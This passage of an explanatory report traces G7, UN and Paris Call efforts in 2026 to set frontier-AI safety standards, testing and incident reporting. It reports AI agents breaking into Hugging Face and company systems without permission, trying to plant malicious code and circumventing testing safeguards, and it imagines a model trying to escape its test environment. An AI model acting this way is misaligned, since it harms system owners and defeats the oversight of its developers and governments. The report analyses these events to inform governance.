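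Disagreement over who should write the standards is also easy to document but hard to connect to the lack of binding rules. Macron wanted the democracies to write them jointly, while Hassabis wanted an American body to do it. Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* argues that whoever defines the levels of risk and the conditions of access will hold much of the power over AI. But no account of the lunch describes the leaders arguing about who should write the standards. They could all favour "standards" without settling that question. The disagreement would have become a serious obstacle once there was a draft, which would have had to name the body that writes the tests.

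### The Brookings plan

On 1 July Brookings argued that the G7 should accept the executives' offer of a standards body, but include governments and civil society along with the companies and make the standards enforceable. If compliance is voluntary, it said, the result is "only a suggestion, not a standard".

Brookings also wanted behavioural standards, covering how companies treat the people and businesses that depend on them, in addition to the technical standards that companies already write. One such technical standard, the Model Context Protocol, specifies how an AI model connects to outside tools. A start-up might, for example, sell a legal assistant built on a large laboratory's model. If the laboratory launched its own legal assistant and then gave the start-up slower service, it would break no technical standard, because the connection would still work as specified. A behavioural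 standard could require the laboratory to serve the start-up on fair terms and let auditors check.

The Brookings proposal would address a weakness in the executives' proposals, which offered little to smaller companies. But it is mostly about competition, and the governments at Évian were worried about hacking. They could adopt every behavioural standard on the Brookings list and still have no agreed way to decide whether a model like Mythos was safe to release. Its call for enforcement applies equally to safety tests, but Brookings does not name a body to do the enforcing and relies on two examples from finance.

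### How financial standards get their force

The first example is the Financial Action Task Force, which works against money laundering. In 1990 it issued forty recommendations, including that banks should verify who their customers are and report suspicious payments. No treaty obliges a country to follow them, but officials from other countries examine its laws and how well they work. The task force can put a country with serious failings on a "grey list", and it puts the worst cases on a black list, which in 2025 consisted of North Korea, Iran and Myanmar.

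The black list works through other countries' laws. A bank in Frankfurt has to look much harder at a payment from a blacklisted country, and German regulators can punish it if it doesn't. The extra checks cost money, so the bank may raise its fees or refuse the business. Importers in the blacklisted country then struggle to pay their suppliers and complain to their own government. The task force never fines anyone and depends on thousands of banks wanting to stay out of trouble with their own regulators.

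The second example is the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision. The central bank governors of the Group of Ten, a larger group than the G7, set it up at the end of 1974, after the German bank Herstatt collapsed and left foreign banks unpaid. Brookings wrongly writes that G7 leaders created it after the 2008 financial crisis. The committee agreed its first capital standard in 1988, and after 2008 it produced Basel III, a stricter set of rules.

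Under Basel III, a bank with €100 billion in risk-weighted assets needs at least €4.5 billion in common equity, roughly the shareholders' own money, plus a €2.5 billion buffer. The Basel Committee cannot make any bank hold this money. The European Union and the United States wrote the requirement into their own rules, as countries also do with the Financial Stability Board's standards. A bank that dips into the buffer faces limits on dividends and bonuses, and supervisors can take much harsher steps against a bank that falls below the minimum.

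Both systems are applied less strictly to powerful countries. In 2016 the task force's reviewers rated the United States non-compliant on identifying companies' real owners, but the task force never put it on either list. The United States also missed the January 2023 deadline for the last part of Basel III. The problem would be worse for an AI standard, because the country best able to ignore it would also have most of the AI laboratories.

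For AI, large customers could play the part that the Frankfurt bank played. The digital ministers had already recognised a role for guidelines on how governments buy AI, and suggested that private companies could use them too. The ministers wanted to speed up adoption, but the same guidelines could also enforce a standard. If every G7 government bought only models that had passed a common test, the test would bind suppliers by contract, without a treaty or a new regulator. A laboratory could still release an untested model, but it could not sell it to tax offices, public hospitals or armies. That would put pressure on a company with government customers, but would do nothing about one that publishes its weights for free.

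### The case for voluntary standards

Both of the Brookings examples began as something close to suggestions. The task force published its first list of uncooperative countries in 2000, ten years after its recommendations, and the Basel Committee existed for about fourteen years before it agreed on a capital standard. Governments learned what they could measure and whom they could trust before they introduced penalties, and Hassabis proposed the same order for AI. AI is moving too fast for anyone to wait ten years, but governments should still try out a test before basing a ban on it.

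A bad test also does more harm once it is law. If the G7 had agreed in June that every frontier model must pass a certain hacking test, the models might have outgrown it within months, and a laboratory could then have met its legal duty with a test that no longer revealed anything. The OECD needed about sixteen months to replace its first questionnaire with a better one. Seven legislatures would probably need longer to replace a test, and until they did, companies would have a legal reason to keep using the outdated one.

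Voluntary standards were also more politically feasible. The United States had endorsed a non-binding declaration at the New Delhi summit but rejected global governance there. If the other leaders had insisted on enforcement at Évian, they would probably have got no standards.

Defenders of the G7 add that its members keep their word. Kirton (2025), in *G7 AI Governance*, puts their average compliance with AI commitments at 92%, against 78% for G7 commitments on all subjects. He prepared the paper for a discussion that Amazon Web Services helped to organise. The 92% average covers only four of the 127 commitments that G7 summits had made on AI and quantum computing. One of the four, which scored 100%, was a 2019 promise to "continue to explore ways" to advance and share work on AI, which was easy to keep. This is weak evidence that governments would keep a more demanding promise, and even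 weaker evidence that companies would.

A voluntary standard is most likely to fail among the companies. A leading laboratory loses little by submitting a model for 30 days of tests, and it improves its reputation with customers and governments. A laboratory that has fallen behind and is running out of money may be unable to wait. If it skips the tests and wins customers, the others will start to wonder why they still take part. Brookings is right that somebody eventually has to be able to stop that company, but the rule does not have to be ready on the first day. Governments could start with voluntary tests and set a date for making them compulsory, which would give the testers time to improve and warn the laboratories what to expect. Hassabis's plan includes a compulsory stage but sets no date for it, and the Hiroshima process still has no compulsory stage three years after it began.

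## What governments did with the idea after June

Macron left Évian promising that ministers would work out the details of his platform of democracies in September. At the lunch, the leaders had mainly discussed who should be able to use frontier models. By September, governments were also worried about models themselves breaking into computer systems. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and that summer several versions of Anthropic's Claude had entered a company's systems without permission and tried to plant malicious code. These incidents happened during the laboratories' own tests.

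### Solomon's technology stability board

On Tuesday 22 September Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, said he had spoken to his G7 counterparts that day about setting up an international "technology stability board". It would evaluate AI models before their release, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). He had discussed AI safety with other G20 countries the previous Friday. Carney had said a week earlier that a global body along the lines of the Financial Stability Board would make sense, a comparison he had reportedly already made at the lunch.

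Nobody has reported a launch date, budget or member list for the board. It is also unclear whether the talks on 22 September were the ministerial meeting Macron had promised, or whether they produced any text.

The Financial Stability Board does not inspect banks itself. If Solomon's board likewise left testing to national institutes, it would depend on the US government's testers for much of what it knew about American models, as Altman's forum would. Solomon's reported remarks suggest that the board would do its own evaluations, like the American body Hassabis wanted, but they are too brief to confirm this.

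His talks with G20 countries also suggest a wider membership than Amodei had in mind. China belongs to both the G20 and the Financial Stability Board, so it would be strange to leave China out of a body copied from the board.

The next day, reporters asked Solomon whether Canada was taking the lead. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026), his answer suggested that it was not, though he said Canada was "absolutely advocating alongside our partners" for rules on AI safety and reliability. In June, Carney had reportedly been willing to let Washington lead, but by the time Solomon spoke, Trump had told the United Nations that he wanted no part of anything global.

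### The joint statement at the United Nations

Leaders had gathered in New York that week for the UN General Assembly. Carney and the leaders of about 20 other countries, including Germany, Finland, Norway, Ireland, South Africa and Turkey, issued a joint statement on frontier models. They wrote that capable AI systems had recently been "circumventing testing safeguards" and getting into real systems without authorisation. They asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, "enable verification" and bring states together "when capability thresholds are crossed".

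BNN Bloomberg dates the statement to Tuesday 22 September and puts the number of countries at 20. *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026), a story from the news agency AFP published in the Jakarta Post, dates it to Monday 21 September and puts the number at more than 20. Monday is probably right, because the AFP story appeared while it was still Monday evening in New York.

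AFP described the leaders as urging binding safety measures. Their request for an institution was much more cautious, because a government can "explore" an idea for years without creating anything. But the institution they described would have been more ambitious than Altman's forum, because it would have used capability thresholds and verification. A capability threshold is a level of ability, agreed beforehand, at which a model becomes a matter for governments. One threshold might be the ability to take over a power company's network without human help. If a laboratory found during training that its new model could do this, the institution would call the member states together, perhaps months before the model was due for release. The member states could then verify the laboratory's finding and check whether it had done what it promised in response.

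This would have suited the summer's incidents better than Hassabis's plan for tests shortly before release. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was still testing unreleased systems, so a certificate for the public version would have come too late to prevent the break-in.

On Tuesday Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme to control for the artificial intelligence". That ruled out American support, at least for now, for the institution Carney and the others wanted. It did not obviously rule out what Hassabis had asked for, since an American body that tests models for the American market would be national rather than global. The speech therefore made the narrowest June proposal look more realistic than the broader ones, but gave other countries little reason to expect a say in how that body was run.

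### Amodei and Altman at the Security Council

France presided over the UN Security Council in September and convened a meeting on AI on the 23rd. Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, explained why in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle* (2026). He wrote that the summer's incidents had happened even though OpenAI and Anthropic had promised to secure their models better, and that it would be naive to think governments knew about all of them. He called the meeting the first step in an international effort to regulate AI that would take time but was irreversible.

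Altman attended in person, while Amodei and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face joined by video. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) describes the company heads as pleading with the United Nations to set controls on their own technology. Altman repeated his call for common standards on measuring capabilities and assessing risks. He also made two requests related to the Hugging Face case: fast and accurate systems for reporting and classifying AI incidents, and secure channels for governments and operators of critical infrastructure to warn each other, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

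Amodei's proposals had changed more. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reports that he suggested narrow agreements that all countries could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted evaluation and verification systems that would let states assess what frontier models can do. In June he had reportedly asked for a coalition of democracies and a chip trade that excluded China. The two positions are compatible, but he no longer seemed to see the coalition as the only forum, and he was now addressing one where China has a veto.

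### The October meeting of G7 ministers

France chaired an online meeting of the G7's digital ministers on 20 October. Japan's communications ministry published a provisional translation of the chair's statement on AI security the next day. The Japanese editor Kanehiro Akinai describes the statement in detail in *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明* (2026).

In the statement, France divided the risks of frontier models into two groups. Some come from the models themselves, through cybersecurity problems and unintended behaviour that could lead to a loss of control. Others come from people who misuse the models for cyberattacks or to develop chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The ministers discussed measures that developers could take at every stage, including before a model goes on the market. Like the UN statement, their discussion covered earlier stages of development than a test shortly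 before release would.

The statement sets out a need for G7 members to coordinate and converge on how they understand, identify and report risks and incidents. For example, if British testers found that a model had tried to escape from its test environment, their Japanese and Canadian colleagues would ideally hear about it quickly, in terms they could match to their own findings. But the statement sets no deadline for such a report and makes no one responsible for sending it. Developers would cooperate voluntarily. The members would draw on existing work, such as that of the OECD, the international network of AI testing institutes and the main standards organisations, rather than found a new testing agency.

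They would also use the reporting scheme from the Hiroshima AI Process. According to Akinai, 31 organisations had published answers to the new questionnaire by 2 October, compared with 19 in the first batch in April 2025. The number of Japanese companies stayed at seven, although Japan had started the process.

The most concrete new idea was a high-level group to connect the four G7 groups that already handle parts of the problem, particularly in a serious, fast-moving incident. It was raised only as an option. Of the existing groups, one covers digital policy, one brings together national cybersecurity agencies, one consists of cyber experts from finance ministries and central banks, and one belongs to the foreign ministries. An AI-assisted attack on a payment system could concern all four at once.

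Such a group might have helped in June, when the Commerce Department's order took Fable 5 offline on a Friday evening. Allied governments would have had named officials in Washington to ask what the danger was and how long the order would last. But the group could not have made the Americans answer or restored anyone's access.

### Why France issued a chair's statement

Every member has to accept a G7 declaration, so any of them can hold out for weaker wording, as the United States apparently did over data centres. The G7's declaration (2026) of 29 May begins "We, the G7 Digital and Technology Ministers". The UK government's page on the *G7 Digital and Technology Ministerial Declaration* (2026) describes it as "agreed at the G7", and *Results of the G7 Digital and Technology Ministerial Meeting* (2026), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, calls it the meeting's outcome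 document.

A chair's statement is the host's account of a discussion. The host normally consults the other members, but they do not adopt the text, so none of them has promised to do what is in it. A 2025 statement from the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, for example, carries only the names of its two chairs. The host can therefore more easily include ideas that some members like and others only tolerate.

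In the October text, France presents the view that the opportunities and risks of frontier models are inherently global as its presidency's own, not as the ministers' joint view. On coordination, the text says the members "were able to explore" several possible measures, including the high-level group. A minister who opposed the group could still accept that as an accurate description of the meeting.

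There is no public explanation of why France chose a chair's statement. The United States took part in the meeting, four weeks after Trump's speech, and might well have refused a joint text that described AI risks as global. The short online meeting may also have left little time to negotiate one. The G7 had agreed on a declaration on AI in May but produced only a chair's statement in October, even though the incidents in between had made the subject more urgent.

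The five guest countries from Évian also joined the ministers' talks in October, but only for the discussion on protecting children online. The discussion on AI security was limited to the G7 members and the OECD, so India was absent, although Modi had asked at the lunch for access to frontier models and for common testing frameworks.

### The Paris Call

Macron then tried a format in which no government could delay the others. On 9 November he brought together about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, in Paris and by video, and invited them to sign a declaration, the Paris Call for AI safety and security. Its supporters listed the Évian lunch among the meetings that led to it. The declaration included the phrase "inherently global", which France had used in its own name in October.

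The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists Canada, France, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain as supporters. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Japan, the United Kingdom and Sierra Leone, so four of the seven G7 countries were now supporters. Germany and Italy were on neither list, although Germany had signed the UN statement in September.

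Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the three leading American laboratories, signed the Paris Call, accepting commitments alongside foreign governments. Microsoft, Mistral, Cohere and several smaller companies also signed. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*. The American government did take part in the discussions through Scott Bessent, who had been at the lunch in June.

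The supporters made promises in three areas:

- **Testing.** They would develop a common framework for evaluating models, publish findings that are not sensitive in a standard format and create a public collection of tests and results.
- **Responsibility.** Developers would disclose their models' abilities and known risks, and build in ways to shut models down, including during training and internal use. Governments would clarify who is liable when a model does large-scale damage across borders.
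- **Warnings.** They would try to classify incidents in the same way and share information about serious ones. Governments would give whistleblowers confidential channels.

The shutdown promise covers only operations the developer controls, so Mistral could sign it even though it sells models that customers run themselves. Developers only acknowledged that people might remove the safeguards from such models and that addressing this risk is important.

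Mensch had feared that companies would export an American standard to Europe. The Paris Call partly addresses his concern, since signatories promise to comply strictly with standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities". Each country can therefore choose its own standards or recognise someone else's. But the promise means little in a country whose authorities have set no standards. In the EU, companies already had to comply with the AI Act.

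CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration was weak, Stanciuc reports. The supporters did not agree on common limits, such as a level of hacking ability above which no signatory would release a model without certain safeguards. The text also has no penalty for a company that breaks its promises. Outsiders can check some of the promises, however. By the end of 2027, anyone will be able to see whether the public collection exists and whether its results are comparable.

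In the Paris commitments, the American laboratories promised to support evaluation by qualified outsiders only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". For them, this qualification may matter more than the absence of penalties. If the administration repeated its September request to keep unreleased models from British testers, OpenAI and Anthropic could probably comply without breaking the commitments.

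### Comparing the later plans with the June proposal

| Plan | Who leads? | Who belongs? | What would testers examine? | What can anyone enforce? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei and Hassabis, June and July | The United States | Democracies for Amodei; an American body working with them for Hassabis | Frontier models before release | Chip controls for Amodei; later, a ban on US deployment for Hassabis |
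| Solomon's board, September | Nobody named | Undecided; he spoke to G7 and G20 countries | Models before release | Nothing reported |
| Joint statement at the UN, September | Nobody named | Possibly any UN member | Whether models cross agreed capability thresholds | Nothing yet |
| Chair's statement, October | France, as G7 president | G7 members, with the OECD taking part | No common test; developers' measures at every stage | Nothing |
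| Paris Call, November | France, as host | Any government, company or research group that signs | Frontier models, for misuse and loss of control | Only existing national rules |

None of the four later plans calls for American leadership or includes Amodei's embargo on chips for China. They also leave out the trusted partners scheme, because access to American models remained a matter between Washington and each country or company. Governments kept common testing, which Riparbelli had called the most realistic part of the June proposal, and extended it to models still in development, but they made no progress on enforcement.

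### The G7 and G20 in 2027

The United States takes over the G7 presidency from France for 2027 and will then set the group's priorities, call its meetings and write any chair's statements. In that limited sense, the United States will lead the G7's work on AI that year whether or not anyone accepts the June proposal.

The United States could create the high-level group, let it lapse or use it mainly to coordinate against China. Trump's speech and the missing American signature in Paris make a new global institution very unlikely under his presidency. A network of national testers built around an American body would fit better with both, and with Hassabis's hope that American tests would become the basis of international ones.

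The United Kingdom has the G20 presidency in 2027 and wants to take international AI standards there, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). The G20 would bring in China, India and Brazil, as it did with the Financial Stability Board. But it too works by consensus, and the United States is a member, so the UK would need wording that both Washington and Beijing could accept, probably on something narrow such as how to report an incident.
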